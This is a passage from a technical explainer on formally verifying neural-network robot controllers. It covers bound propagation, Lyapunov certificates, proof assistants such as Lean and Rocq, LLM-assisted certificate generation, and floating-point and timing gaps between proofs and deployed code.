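Affine propagation bounds each neuron by straight lines in x instead of constants, so it keeps track of how the neurons vary together. Here 2x + 1 is never negative, so h₁ = 2x + 1 exactly. The other neuron switches on at x = 0. Its graph lies below the line x + 1/2, which joins its two end points, and above the line 2αx for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

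w ≥ (2x + 1) − 2(x + 1/2) = 0,
w ≤ (2x + 1) − 4αx.

With α = 1/2 the second bound is 1 at every tilt, so 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 and the robot stays in its range. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound rises to 2 at one end of the range, and the proof fails. Verifiers therefore search for good values of α. They also split the proof into cases, with a neuron fixed as on in one case and off in the other. The best-known program of this kind is α,β-CROWN.

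On larger networks, more precise methods can prove many more properties. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 30 properties of networks that classify handwritten digits. Interval propagation proved none, a basic form of affine propagation proved 6, and an external program with more refined bounds proved 13.

### A Lyapunov function for plant and network together

Proving where the robot ends up requires the network's formula as well as the plant's, because the bound on w is not enough. In the small loop, x' = 1 for tilts between −1/2 and 0, and x' = 1 − 4x for tilts between 0 and 1/2. The only resting tilt is 1/4, so the proof uses V = (x − 1/4)². For positive tilts V' = −8(x − 1/4)², and for negative tilts V' = 2(x − 1/4), which is below −1/2. V' is negative everywhere except at 1/4, so the robot converges to that tilt from any start in the range.

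Few people could guess a suitable Lyapunov function V for a system with several state variables, so most methods train a second network to act as V. A learner trains this network on sampled states, and a checker then searches the whole region, including states that were not sampled, for any state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If the checker finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again. The process ends when the checker proves that no violation exists. The learner can use any heuristic, because a bad candidate fails the check. However, the process may never end, and that would not show that the robot is unstable.

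*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses rectified linear units for V. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is affine in each. An affine function takes its smallest value over a region at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant within a region, so the plant's equations are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. In one example, eight neurons divide a plane into 16 regions, and the checker finds violations in ten of them. The learner then trains on counterexamples from those ten.

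They also prove that checking such a V is co-NP-complete. A single bad state is enough to refute a wrong candidate, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can verify every correct candidate in polynomial time. Faster software still helps, and their program lists the regions of a network more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

Another way to reduce the checking is to choose a network that satisfies some of the conditions automatically. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use architectures for V that are positive away from the target whatever the weights are. They check the remaining conditions with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-tracking system.

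### What each checker leaves to trust

*Sum-of-squares programs* suit polynomial plants. They look for a way to write −V' as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. Take the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, with V = x² + y². Then

−V' = x²(1 − y)² + x⁴ + 2y² + x²(1 − x² − y²).

Inside the unit disc no term is negative, and the sum is zero only at the origin, so the origin is asymptotically stable. The solver that finds such an identity uses rounded decimals, so its raw output satisfies the identity only approximately. Someone has to convert the decimals to exact fractions or trust the solver's tolerance. The method can also miss valid proofs. No polynomial V proves that this system is stable from every starting state, but V = ln(1 + x²) + y² does.

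*SMT solvers* decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. To check a Lyapunov function, the user asks for a state that violates the decrease condition. If the solver returns "unsat", no such state exists and the condition is proved. If it returns "sat", it also gives a counterexample. Z3, cvc5 and Yices are exact on polynomials. dReal also handles sines and exponentials, but it can return "delta-sat", which means that a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution. This neither proves nor refutes the condition. Without a separate proof, an "unsat" result can be trusted only if the whole solver is trusted.

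*Bound propagation* handles networks best and runs well on graphics cards, but it relies on the verifier's code and floating-point arithmetic being correct. It also usually checks an exported copy of the network, and errors in the export can change what the network computes.

*A proof kernel* trusts the least but needs a complete proof.

| Checker | Works best on | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|
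| Sum-of-squares program | Polynomial plants with few variables | Numerical solver and its tolerance, unless someone makes the result exact |
| SMT solver | Short formulas and small networks | The whole solver |
| Bound propagation | Networks over a bounded region | Verifier, its arithmetic and the exported network |
| Proof kernel | Any statement with a written proof | The kernel, and the reader's understanding of the definitions |

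### The gap around the target

Many published checks leave out a small ball around the target state. The decrease condition is hardest to check there, because V' is zero at the target and close to zero nearby.

The two-neuron policy shows the difficulty. Near the target, V' is the product of 2e and −4e, where e = x − 1/4 is the distance from the target. If e lies between −0.01 and 0.01, interval arithmetic bounds the two factors independently, as if both could be positive, and gives only V' ≤ 0.0008. Smaller boxes give smaller bounds, but the bound on a box that contains the target always stays positive. An SMT solver with a tolerance has a similar problem. If dReal weakens the query "V' ≥ 0" to "V' ≥ −0.001", every tilt within 0.011 of the target satisfies it, so the solver may return "delta-sat" even though V is a valid Lyapunov function.

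Leaving out the ball around the target makes the check succeed but weakens the theorem. The theorem then shows that the robot comes close to the target, but not that it converges, because the robot might circle the target forever inside the ball.

When a solver proves the Lyapunov conditions for only some states, a separate argument can cover the rest. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural controller that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions outside a small spherical region of states. Inside that region, the proof of convergence used a linear approximation and a bound on the second derivatives. It required the region's radius to be less than 0.0617, and the region met this condition.

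In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much these relaxations matter by running five existing tools on a total of 51 systems. The tools verified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those results met the exact conditions, which allow no excluded ball and no tolerance. Of the other eight, four were "delta-sat" answers and four were sum-of-squares certificates that failed the stricter check.

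### LLM2Cert

The LLM2Cert system uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to propose a formula for the certificate and, where the plant needs one, for the controller. Software turns the proposal into exact conditions, tests them at sampled states, and then sends each condition to SMT solvers or to Lean. A counterexample goes back to the model, which generates a new proposal.

When a condition goes to Lean, the same language model writes the proof. The model cannot change the statement, and the software rejects placeholders and extra axioms, so the model cannot succeed by weakening the theorem after making its proposal.

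In one task, a controller must keep a plant with a cosine in its equations out of a forbidden disc. The model proposed the unit disc as the safe region, so the proof had to show that the motion points inwards everywhere on the unit circle. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal requires bounded variables, which this task lacks, and cvc5 ran out of time. Lean accepted the model's third proof. On the circle, the controller adds at least 1 to the certificate's rate of increase, the terms that mix the two variables subtract at most 0.7, and the cosine term is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3.

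LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 benchmark tasks. When Cao and colleagues gave the 81 certificates to the SMT solvers alone, with 15 minutes per condition, the solvers verified 59. The other 22 needed Lean for at least one condition, and all 22 involved non-polynomial functions. Lean alone verified 64 of the 81, but averaged almost ten minutes per certificate, compared with less than four seconds for the solvers.

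Lean proved 43 of the 296 conditions in the 81 certificates. The other 253 depend on a solver's answer of "unsat", so most of the results are not kernel-checked from end to end, although the 64 that Lean can handle alone could be. Lean did check the general theorems showing that the conditions imply stability or safety, but those theorems assume that the motion exists and is unique for all time.

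Detailed feedback from Lean helped the model repair many more of its failed proofs. The model retried 26 proofs that had failed on the first attempt. It repaired 1 when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given the raw error messages, and 21 when given organised messages and suggested lemmas.

The controllers are short formulas such as −x/(1 + x²), so none of this verifies a neural network. The language model writes each formula once, and the controller then runs without the model. This is a promising way to design a base controller, but it proves nothing about a learned policy that a robot already has. Most of the benchmark concerns safety. Only 38 of the tasks are about stability or regions of attraction, and LLM2Cert verified 29 of those.

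### Networks as Lean definitions

George and colleagues built TorchLean, a library for defining neural networks in Lean. Users write the definition in a style similar to PyTorch, the most common software for training networks. They can then run that definition in Lean and prove theorems about it, so the proof and the program refer to the same network.

The library includes a proof that interval propagation is sound, meaning that if the input lies in the stated box and every step follows the rules, each neuron's value lies in its computed range. An external program can search for tighter bounds. In the two-neuron example, it would supply the ranges [0, 2] and [−1, 1] and the slope α = 1/2. A checker written in Lean recomputes each line from these numbers and rejects any bound that does not match.

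For a controller, the certificate divides the region into boxes and gives bounds on V and V' in each box. The checker confirms that V is not negative, that V' is below some negative number, and that the boxes cover the region. Boxes at the target again need separate treatment.

The control experiment that George and colleagues report demonstrates the workflow but does not yet certify the controller as stable. It uses networks of width 100 and measures the search for counterexamples. From ten candidate states, Python took 0.015 seconds and found nine with a positive loss, which normally means a violated condition. TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds and found seven. It is roughly 80,000 times slower because it models each 32-bit floating-point operation exactly. Lean also proved an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box, but the bound would have to be zero to show that the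 conditions hold there.

In the benchmark on handwritten digits, the checker used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed. Lean's kernel can't verify calculations with these numbers, so the results depend on Lean's compiler and the computer's processor as well as on the kernel. Rounding in the network that the robot runs is a further problem.

### Proving that a network obeys a monitor

The ModelPlex monitor for the corridor robot checks every speed that the policy proposes. Proving in advance that the network always satisfies the monitor's formula would make this check redundant. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops this idea under the name VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is the logic that KeYmaera X uses.

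With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a reaction time of 0.22 seconds, that formula allows any speed up to 25 if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away, and only 0 otherwise. Consider a network that computes the speed from the distance d in centimetres:

v = max(0, d − 5.5) − max(0, d − 30.5).

Below 5.5 centimetres, both terms are 0 and the robot stops. Beyond that, the speed rises with distance until it reaches 25, then stays constant. The network satisfies the formula at every distance, so the existing safety proof applies to it for any length of time, and no one has to analyse the network and the differential equations together.

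For real networks, a verifier has to do the middle step. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but proofs about moving vehicles produce polynomial ones, such as a braking distance that grows with the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which splits a polynomial question into linear ones and uses exact arithmetic where the linear approximation is inconclusive. They applied it to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the regions where the networks fail in others.

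VerSAILLE proves safety but not convergence. It relies on KeYmaera X for the model and a separate verifier for the network. Its main advantage is that the network only has to meet a condition on each decision, which is much easier to check than a property of the whole motion.

### Certificates for policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually produces a candidate for V. Along with the policy, many algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state. This cost should fall as the robot approaches its target, but because the algorithms discount future costs, the value function can rise during a good motion.

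Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a correction network to the value function and relax the decrease condition on the resulting function, V. V may rise for a few steps, as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its present value. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, for example, V may go from 1 to 1.5 and then to 0.6, because (0.4 × 1.5 + 1.6 × 0.6)/2 = 0.78, which is below 1.

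A two-step condition can prove stability for more discount factors than a one-step condition. For the linear system that replaces x with 2x + u at each step, the policy with the lowest discounted cost stabilizes the system whenever the discount factor exceeds 1/3. A one-step condition proves stability only for discount factors above 0.81, while a two-step condition proves it for those above 0.62.

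Long and colleagues then tested policies from three standard algorithms that swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The relaxed condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart. If the samples are random, this is good evidence that violations occupy less than about 0.03 percent of the pendulum's state space. It is not a proof, and because one motion passes through many states, it could still reach a violation even if violations are rare. They also left out a small ball around the target. Even with exact arithmetic in the checker, a claim of convergence to the target would be false, because such policies often settle near the target and not exactly at it.

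The researchers obtained formal proofs, with α,β-CROWN, for controllers that they trained together with V so that they would be provable. The policies trained only for performance have statistical evidence instead. Looking three steps ahead instead of one more than doubled the volume of the certified region for the pendulum and increased it by 10 percent for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. With the longer lookahead, however, the robot may briefly leave the certified region before it converges, so the certificate does not guarantee safety along the way.

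### How large the proved systems are

| Plant | State variables | Controller | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitated iron ball | 3 | Network | dReal and a local argument |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Network | α,β-CROWN |
| New test systems in LLM2Cert, 8 of 14 verified | 5 to 10 | Formula | SMT solvers and Lean |

A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting those of the object it holds. Long and colleagues have not applied their method to humanoids or dexterous hands.

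The number of state variables matters so much because most checkers divide the state space into boxes. With 100 divisions per variable, the quadrotor has 10¹² boxes and the arm has 10²⁸. At a billion boxes per second, the arm would take about 300 billion years. Good checkers are far faster because they divide only where they have to, but their running time still grows steeply with the number of variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a fast checker for graphics cards but lists this growth as an open problem.

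Benchmarks can make progress look larger than it is. Cao and colleagues collected 233 published test cases, of which 29 nominally had five or more state variables. They kept only 7 of those 29, because some of the others were near-copies and some had extra variables with no real effect on the motion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a stability benchmark for a quadrotor, but its plant is a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations, which makes the problem easier for network verifiers. The resulting proof is about the imitation, so applying it to the original equations still requires a bound on how far the two differ.

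The networks are small as well. A network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output has about 11,000 parameters, while a vision-language-action model with seven billion has over 600,000 times as many. Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to check, since a large network may be simple in the region that matters. But Henzinger and colleagues could not finish a full check of even the satellite's 128-neuron barrier network in two hours. None of these methods seems able to prove stability for a whole vision-language-action model.

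### No formula for a mug

Nobody can write down the theorem for a policy that reads camera images, so more computing power would not be enough to prove it. In the small loop, the network's input is the tilt x, and the inputs to cover are exactly the tilts between −1/2 and 1/2. If the input is an image, the theorem has to cover every image the camera could record at each tilt, in any light and against any background, and no formula describes that set.

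The same problem arises in specifying the task. Manganaris and colleagues explain that formal specification languages start from basic propositions and a function that determines which of them are true in each state. "The robot is in the storage room" is a simple condition on the robot's coordinates, and engineers can combine such conditions into long requirements. "The image shows a mug" has no comparable definition in pixels. A trained classifier could supply one, but then the theorem would show only that the policy is consistent with the classifier's labels, which can be wrong.

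Some properties of image classifiers can be stated precisely. George and colleagues studied a classifier for digits on an 8-by-8 grid. It was right on 349 of 360 test images, and Lean's checker confirmed that for 318 of the 360, no change of at most 0.02 per pixel alters its answer. These results cover slight noise, but not moving the digit one pixel to the side, which typically changes some pixels by far more than 0.02. Similarly, such a result for one photograph of a mug would not cover a photograph of the same mug with its handle turned.

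An engineer can sometimes model the camera with a formula that a verifier can use. If the balancing robot saw only a straight horizon between dark ground and bright sky, a short formula would give the image for each tilt. The theorem would then assume that scene, so it would not apply when a person walked into view.

It is more practical to split the policy into a network that estimates the tilt from the image and a small controller that uses the estimate. The theorem then assumes that the estimate is never wrong by more than, say, 0.02. For the two-neuron controller, with the base controller still using the true tilt, an error within that bound moves the robot's resting tilt by at most 0.01. A proof assistant can check that calculation, but the 0.02 has to come from testing the camera and the network where the robot will work.

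## From the controller on paper to the code that runs

The small loop's theorem assumes that u equals −3x + w at every instant and that x, u and w are real numbers. But a computer reads the tilt at intervals, takes time to work out a command, and rounds its results. With any of these differences, a correct proof may no longer guarantee that the loop is stable. Engineers can calculate how much of each difference the loop tolerates, and they can do much of that calculation in a proof assistant.

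### How often the controller has to read the tilt

Suppose the computer reads the tilt every T seconds and holds the command constant in between. For a constant command, the plant x' = x + u has the solution x(t) = eᵗx(0) + (eᵗ − 1)u. With w = 0, a reading of xₖ produces the command −3xₖ, so the next reading is

xₖ₊₁ = eᵀxₖ − 3(eᵀ − 1)xₖ = (3 − 2eᵀ)xₖ.

The readings shrink to zero exactly when the factor 3 − 2eᵀ lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, and it is above −1 as long as eᵀ < 2. The loop is therefore stable only for

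T < ln 2 ≈ 0.69 seconds.

At T = ln 1.5, about 0.41 seconds, the factor is zero, so the robot is exactly upright at the next reading. With a longer period, the robot overshoots.

The earlier theorem about the policy survives sampling up to that same period. If |w| ≤ 1, the policy can change the next reading by at most eᵀ − 1. For T up to 0.41 seconds, a tilt within 1/2 then leads to a next tilt of at most

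(3 − 2eᵀ)/2 + (eᵀ − 1) = 1/2,

and the same calculation covers every moment between the readings. The readings do not even have to be evenly spaced, provided that no gap exceeds 0.41 seconds. For longer periods the guaranteed bound rises quickly. It is 0.92 at 0.5 seconds, 2.3 at 0.6 seconds and 5.4 at 0.65 seconds, and at ln 2 there is no bound at all.

### How late a command can arrive

If the controller now runs continuously but acts on measurements that are τ seconds old, then u(t) = −3x(t − τ). The phase margin already gave a limit of about 0.435 seconds for τ, and the loop's equation confirms it. At the limit the robot oscillates with constant amplitude, and x = cos(ωt) satisfies the equation only if 3 cos(ωτ) = 1 and 3 sin(ωτ) = ω, which gives ω = √8 and τ ≈ 0.435. With a longer delay, the oscillations grow.

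Engineers often treat a held command as a delay of half a period, since that is the average age of the reading it is based on. For the small loop, this rule would allow periods up to 0.87 seconds, but the true limit is 0.69 seconds.

Real controllers usually have both problems. If the computer needs a whole period to work out each command, the command based on one reading takes effect only at the next, and

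xₖ₊₁ = eᵀxₖ − 3(eᵀ − 1)xₖ₋₁.

This recursion is stable only if 3(eᵀ − 1) < 1, so T must be below ln(4/3), about 0.29 seconds. A controller that was safe at two readings per second now needs at least 3.5 readings per second.

### A slow policy above a fast inner loop

A policy that runs at 6 hertz, as OpenVLA does, could control the small robot without a base controller, even if each command took a full period to compute, because this robot falls slowly. For a robot that falls and responds five times as fast, all the limits above are five times shorter. Holding each command for a sixth of a second would then be too long, even with no computing delay.

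With a fast base controller underneath, the policy has much more time. Suppose the policy computes w = kx from a reading and holds it for T seconds while the base controller acts continuously. Then

xₖ₊₁ = (e⁻²ᵀ + (k/2)(1 − e⁻²ᵀ))xₖ.

For any k between −2 and 2, the factor stays between −1 and 1 for every period T. This agrees with the small-gain theorem, which also guarantees stability for such policies under any delay. A stronger policy has a deadline, even if it acts in the stabilizing direction. With k = −3, the loop becomes unstable when T exceeds 0.80 seconds.

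Action chunks raise a different difficulty. A policy with a perfect model could bring the robot upright by planning several seconds of commands from one observation, but without feedback, the unstable plant amplifies the effect of anything the plan leaves out. A steady gust of 0.1 adds 0.065 to the tilt over half a second and 0.64 over two seconds, but never more than 0.05 when the base controller runs underneath. Motor lag, which is a property of the robot rather than the code, also uses up part of the time allowance.

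### Rounding in the wrapper

Ordinary rounding barely affects a controller as simple as u = −3x + w. In single precision, which stores about seven decimal digits, the computed command is off by less than 0.0000002 when |x| ≤ 1/2 and |w| ≤ 1. The theorem still applies if this error is counted as part of w, and the bound on the tilt then rises by less than a ten-millionth.

A coarse sensor has a more visible effect. If the controller receives the tilt rounded to the nearest 0.01, any tilt below 0.005 reads as zero and the motors do nothing. The tilt grows until the reading changes, the controller pushes back, and the cycle repeats. With ten readings per second, the tilt stays below 0.006 but does not converge to zero, so the proof of asymptotic stability no longer applies to this robot.

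Some numerical faults are more serious because they disable part of the wrapper. Suppose the program keeps time by adding 0.001 to a single-precision number every millisecond. Large floating-point numbers are further apart than small ones. When this clock reaches 32,768 seconds, which happens after about seven hours, the next number it can represent is 0.004 higher, so adding 0.001 rounds back to the same number and the clock stops. A rule that hands control to the fallback when the policy's last command is more than 0.2 seconds old would never trigger again. *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems* cites a Patriot missile system, where numerical error in the software led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers, as an example of what can go wrong between a model and its code.

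Even the clamp can fail in floating-point arithmetic. A programmer might write it as two rules: if w is greater than 1, set it to 1, and if w is less than −1, set it to −1. For real numbers, a one-line proof shows that the result always lies between −1 and 1. But floating-point arithmetic also has a value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as infinity minus infinity. A network can output NaN if its intermediate values overflow. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so NaN passes both rules and reaches the motor command. The fix is to test whether w lies in the allowed range and to use 0 if it is NaN, but a proof over the real numbers would not reveal the need for this.

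### Rounding in a verified network

Many neural network verifiers reason about real numbers or model floating-point arithmetic inaccurately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this. For a trained network, they searched efficiently for inputs that refute robustness claims made by a complete verifier, which is supposed to settle every question it receives. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give a wrong guarantee. An incomplete verifier may leave questions open, but any guarantee it gives should be correct.

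A policy for the small loop with a single rectified linear unit shows how this can happen:

h = max(0, x + 16,777,216), w = 1.5(h − 16,777,216).

In real arithmetic, w = 1.5x for every tilt x the robot can reach. The gain is below 2, so the robot returns to upright. But in single precision, representable numbers just below 16,777,216 are 1 apart. At a tilt of −0.6, the sum should be 16,777,215.4 but rounds to 16,777,215, so w is −1.5 instead of −0.9. The robot moves away from upright and settles at −0.75. A verifier that correctly bounds the real-valued network would report −0.9, but the robot would run the single-precision network.

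Training is unlikely to produce such weights by accident, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually far smaller. But the search on a trained network needed no unusual weights, so a narrow margin is unsafe if anyone might look for bad inputs. George and colleagues cite Szász and colleagues (2025), who argue that soundness for a real-valued model does not imply soundness for the deployed network.

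Floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A graphics processor may divide a long sum among many threads, and the order can change with the chip or the software library. A verifier that reproduces one order exactly may therefore be wrong about another.

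Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model floating-point effects accurately or conservatively. A conservative proof for the small loop might show that |w| ≤ 0.99 over the real numbers and that rounding changes w by at most 0.01, whatever the order of operations, so |w| ≤ 1 when the code runs. A clamp that handles NaN correctly gives the same bound with far less work.

### Sampled loops in VeriDrone

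VeriDrone, the Rocq project for drones, builds sampling into its model. A system consists of a program step D, a description W of the physical motion, and a time limit Δ. A timer counts down during the motion and cannot go below zero, so the program must run at least once every Δ seconds. It may also run sooner, so the model allows for irregular timing.

Its simplest example is a monitor that limits a quadcopter's speed v in one direction. Existing, unverified software proposes an acceleration a_p, and the monitor accepts it only if

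v + a_p·Δ ≤ v_max.

Otherwise it sets the acceleration to zero. With a limit of 5 metres per second, a speed of 4.9 and Δ = 0.02 seconds, it allows accelerations up to 5 metres per second squared. Malecha and colleagues proved in Rocq that the speed never exceeds the limit, without assuming anything about the proposed acceleration a_p, so a learned policy could supply it. They combined such monitors into one that keeps a quadcopter inside a cube. The proof for this monitor extends to the quadcopter's roll, pitch, yaw and thrust, and requires the monitor to keep the aircraft roughly vertical.

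The proofs depend on rules for reasoning about motion without solving its equations. Malecha and colleagues also proved these rules in Rocq, and discovered only while completing those proofs that several early versions of the rules were unsound for subtle reasons.

They also formalised Lyapunov functions and used them to prove stability, but their printed definition of stability is weaker than Lyapunov's. It requires that for each motion there is some α > 0 such that |x(t)| ≤ α|x(0)| at all times. Each motion can have its own α, so the definition counts upright as stable in the small loop with the clamped 3x policy, where it is unstable. A start at 0.01 ends at 0.5, so α = 50 works, and a start at 0.001 needs α = 500. Requiring a single α for all starting tilts would exclude this case.

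To connect the model with software, VeriDrone can replace the program step D with a C-like program. The speed monitor becomes an if-statement, and the proof must then account for floating-point numbers and show that the program cannot crash. The printed program uses "less than" where the model has "less than or equal to". This is sensible because a sum slightly above the limit may round to exactly the limit, and the stricter test rejects such a sum.

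Malecha and colleagues had begun to build this connection to C but described the steps from C to machine code as possibilities. VeriPhy later made the connection down to machine code for its ground robot. The VeriDrone model also treated sensor readings as exact.

### Programs and certificates without rounding

Another approach is to keep the real numbers and have the program compute with them exactly. ROSCoq, a Rocq framework that Abhishek Anand and Ross Knepper published in 2015, does this for robot programs that communicate by messages. It represents a real number as a procedure that returns a fraction as close to the number as the caller specifies. The proof and the program then use the same numbers, and the program rounds only when it sends a command to the motors.

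With exact arithmetic, some comparisons may never finish. If the wrapper has to decide whether the tilt is above 0.62 and the tilt is exactly 0.62, no finite precision is enough. The program must instead use overlapping answers, such as "above 0.62" and "below 0.63", and accept whichever it can establish first. The handover proof then has to allow for both answers in the overlap. More precision also takes more time, so exact arithmetic makes deadlines harder to guarantee.

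Anand and Knepper ran their program on an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot, and proved properties of how it drives to a requested position. Their proof relies on assumptions about how the motors behave and how messages are delivered. Devadze, Magron and Streif point out in *Computer-Assisted Proofs for Lyapunov Stability via Sums of Squares Certificates* (2020) that ROSCoq does not address stability or robustness.

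Their own work proves stability for polynomial systems, in continuous or discrete time, and removes rounding from the certificate. As with the sum-of-squares method described earlier, a numerical solver finds a decomposition that is only approximately right. The repair is to set aside a small amount of each square before calling the solver, and to use it afterwards to absorb the error. Take x² + xy + y². Setting aside 0.1x² + 0.1y² leaves 0.9x² + xy + 0.9y², for which a rough solver might return (0.95x + 0.53y)² + (0.79y)². This is slightly wrong, but adding the reserve back gives an exact identity:

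x² + xy + y² = (0.95x + 0.53y)² + (0.79y)² + 0.0035(x − y)² + 0.094x² + 0.0915y².

If the error is too large for the reserve, the algorithm repeats the calculation with more precision. The proof assistant Minlog then checks the exact result. Minlog can also extract a program from a proof, and Devadze and colleagues suggest that controllers could be produced this way in the future. So far the method makes the stability certificate exact, but a robot's floating-point controller still needs its own proof.

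### From the C program to the processor

An engineer can also write the stability argument into the C program as annotations, formal statements about the variables at particular lines. For the small loop, the annotation before the control step would state that |x| ≤ 1/2 and |w| ≤ 1. The one after u = −3x + w would state that |u + 3x| ≤ 1, with a small allowance for rounding. A verification tool checks that if the first statement holds, the second holds after the code between them runs. Proving that |x| ≤ 1/2 still holds at the next reading also requires the plant's equation and the maximum period. Neither is in the C program, so the engineer adds them as assumptions.

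For a controller with memory, such as one with integral action, the annotation would bound a Lyapunov function of both the tilt and the stored values. Devadze and colleagues mention earlier work that coupled the verification platform Why3 with Simulink, a standard program for designing controllers, and performed simple stability checks on linear discrete-time systems with quadratic Lyapunov functions. They also cite work that used Frama-C, which checks annotated C code, to prove that a numerical solver for a wave equation is correct. Neither example involves a robot controller with a learned policy.

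Code generation is a shorter route for monitors. In Copilot, a language for run-time monitors, an engineer writes the condition to check and software generates the C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves that the generated C code behaves as the Copilot specification requires. The proof uses a bisimulation, a matching between the states of two systems in which matched states always lead to matched states.

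A team at NASA's Langley Research Center flew such monitors on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The proof covered the correctness of the C code, while randomised tests and measurement tools provided the evidence for bounds on time and memory and for the absence of crashes. This division is reasonable for a monitor that only raises alarms, but a base controller that must act every 0.41 seconds needs stronger evidence about timing.

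Below the C program come four more layers:

- *Compiler.* An ordinary compiler may contain errors, and some settings let it reorder floating-point operations. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C program permits. CakeML provides a similar proof for its own language. Neither proves that the source program controls the robot correctly.
- *Operating system.* CertiKOS is a verified hypervisor, a program that runs underneath operating systems and can keep them separate. Malecha and colleagues suggest connecting it to VeriDrone's proofs.
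- *Drivers.* A proof about x means little if the driver returns the wrong reading. *A New Hierarchical Software Architecture Towards Safety-Critical Aspects of a Drone System* (2019) sets out a method for verifying the drivers of a drone's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer. It models the two data buses that carry the readings, divides the C code into layers, and describes each C function by a Rocq function. Proofs for the layers then combine into one for the whole driver. The bus model itself is an assumption about the hardware.
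- *Scheduler.* The scheduler decides when each program runs. If it delays the small loop's controller once, for half a second, a policy with |w| ≤ 1 can push the robot from a tilt of 0.5 to −0.80. After a delay of one second the tilt could reach −2.9. A proof that assumes a maximum period therefore depends on an analysis of the slowest possible execution, including every other program that can interrupt the controller.

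Malecha and colleagues propose compiling the low-level controller directly into hardware, which would make its timing easier to verify. Slower tasks such as object recognition would run on a separate processor. In Lean, proving a stability theorem does not yet produce a running controller, but Doll and Shames point to the related computer-science library CSLib as a way towards verified embedded controllers.

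### The policy's own software

Proofs cover much less of the software that runs a large policy. Developers usually train the network in one program, export it to another format, and run it with libraries written for a particular graphics processor. George and colleagues warn that an exporter that records a single run can miss branches that the run did not take. Suppose the policy outputs 0 for tilts below 0.2 and three times the tilt for larger ones. If the exporter records a run at a tilt of 0.1, the exported policy will output 0 at every tilt. A verifier would correctly prove the exported policy harmless, even though the original would make the robot fall from any tilt above 0.2.

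Many faults are more ordinary, such as camera software that scales images differently from the training software, or a program that applies a mask or padding rule the verifier did not use. The network still runs and returns plausible numbers, but the certificate is about a different calculation. Besides using one definition for running and proving, TorchLean rejects arrays of the wrong shape before the program runs. It also includes theorems showing that faster, rearranged versions of attention, an operation that most large models use, are equal to the plain definition. These theorems cover the mathematical specification but not the code that performs the operations on the graphics processor, which TorchLean labels as an unverified interface.

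For the small loop, most of this software can stay unverified. If the policy crashes, w can remain at its last value, because the theorem covers any w between −1 and 1, including a constant one. A policy on the same computer can still do harm without sending a bad command, by overwriting the controller's memory or occupying the processor for too long. Running the base controller and the clamp on a separate small processor removes both dangers, provided the clamp also checks what arrives over the connection.

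## The physical robot as an assumption

The small loop's theorems assume the equation x' = x + u, which no inference rule can derive from the physical robot. If an engineer derives the equation from Newton's laws, a proof assistant can check the derivation, but the result then depends on assumptions about the robot's mass, the height of its centre of gravity, a rigid frame and wheels that do not slip. Only measurement can test these assumptions, and while it can contradict an equation, it cannot prove that the equation will hold in the future.

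### Three ways to fall under a true theorem

When w = 0, the small loop follows x' = −2x, and a proof assistant can check the theorem that every tilt decays to zero. Three changes to the robot make it fall, but the theorem remains true.

A heavy load can raise the plant's coefficient from 1 to 3.2. Under the base controller, the tilt then follows x' = 0.2x and grows by 22 percent per second. A tilt of 0.01 takes 23 seconds to reach 1, so a robot that looks steady in a two-second test can still fall. A stronger controller, such as u = −5x, would stabilize the robot.

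If the motors can deliver at most |u| = 2, no controller can recover the robot from a tilt x greater than 2, because even at full effort the tilt grows at a rate of x − 2, which is positive. From a tilt of 2.5, the theorem predicts a tilt of 0.34 after one second, but the real robot is at 3.36.

Motors also take time to respond. Let v be their actual push, which follows the command according to τv' = u − v. The time constant τ is the time in which v covers about 63 percent of a sudden change in the command. With u = −3x, the poles are the roots of

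τs² + (1 − τ)s + 2,

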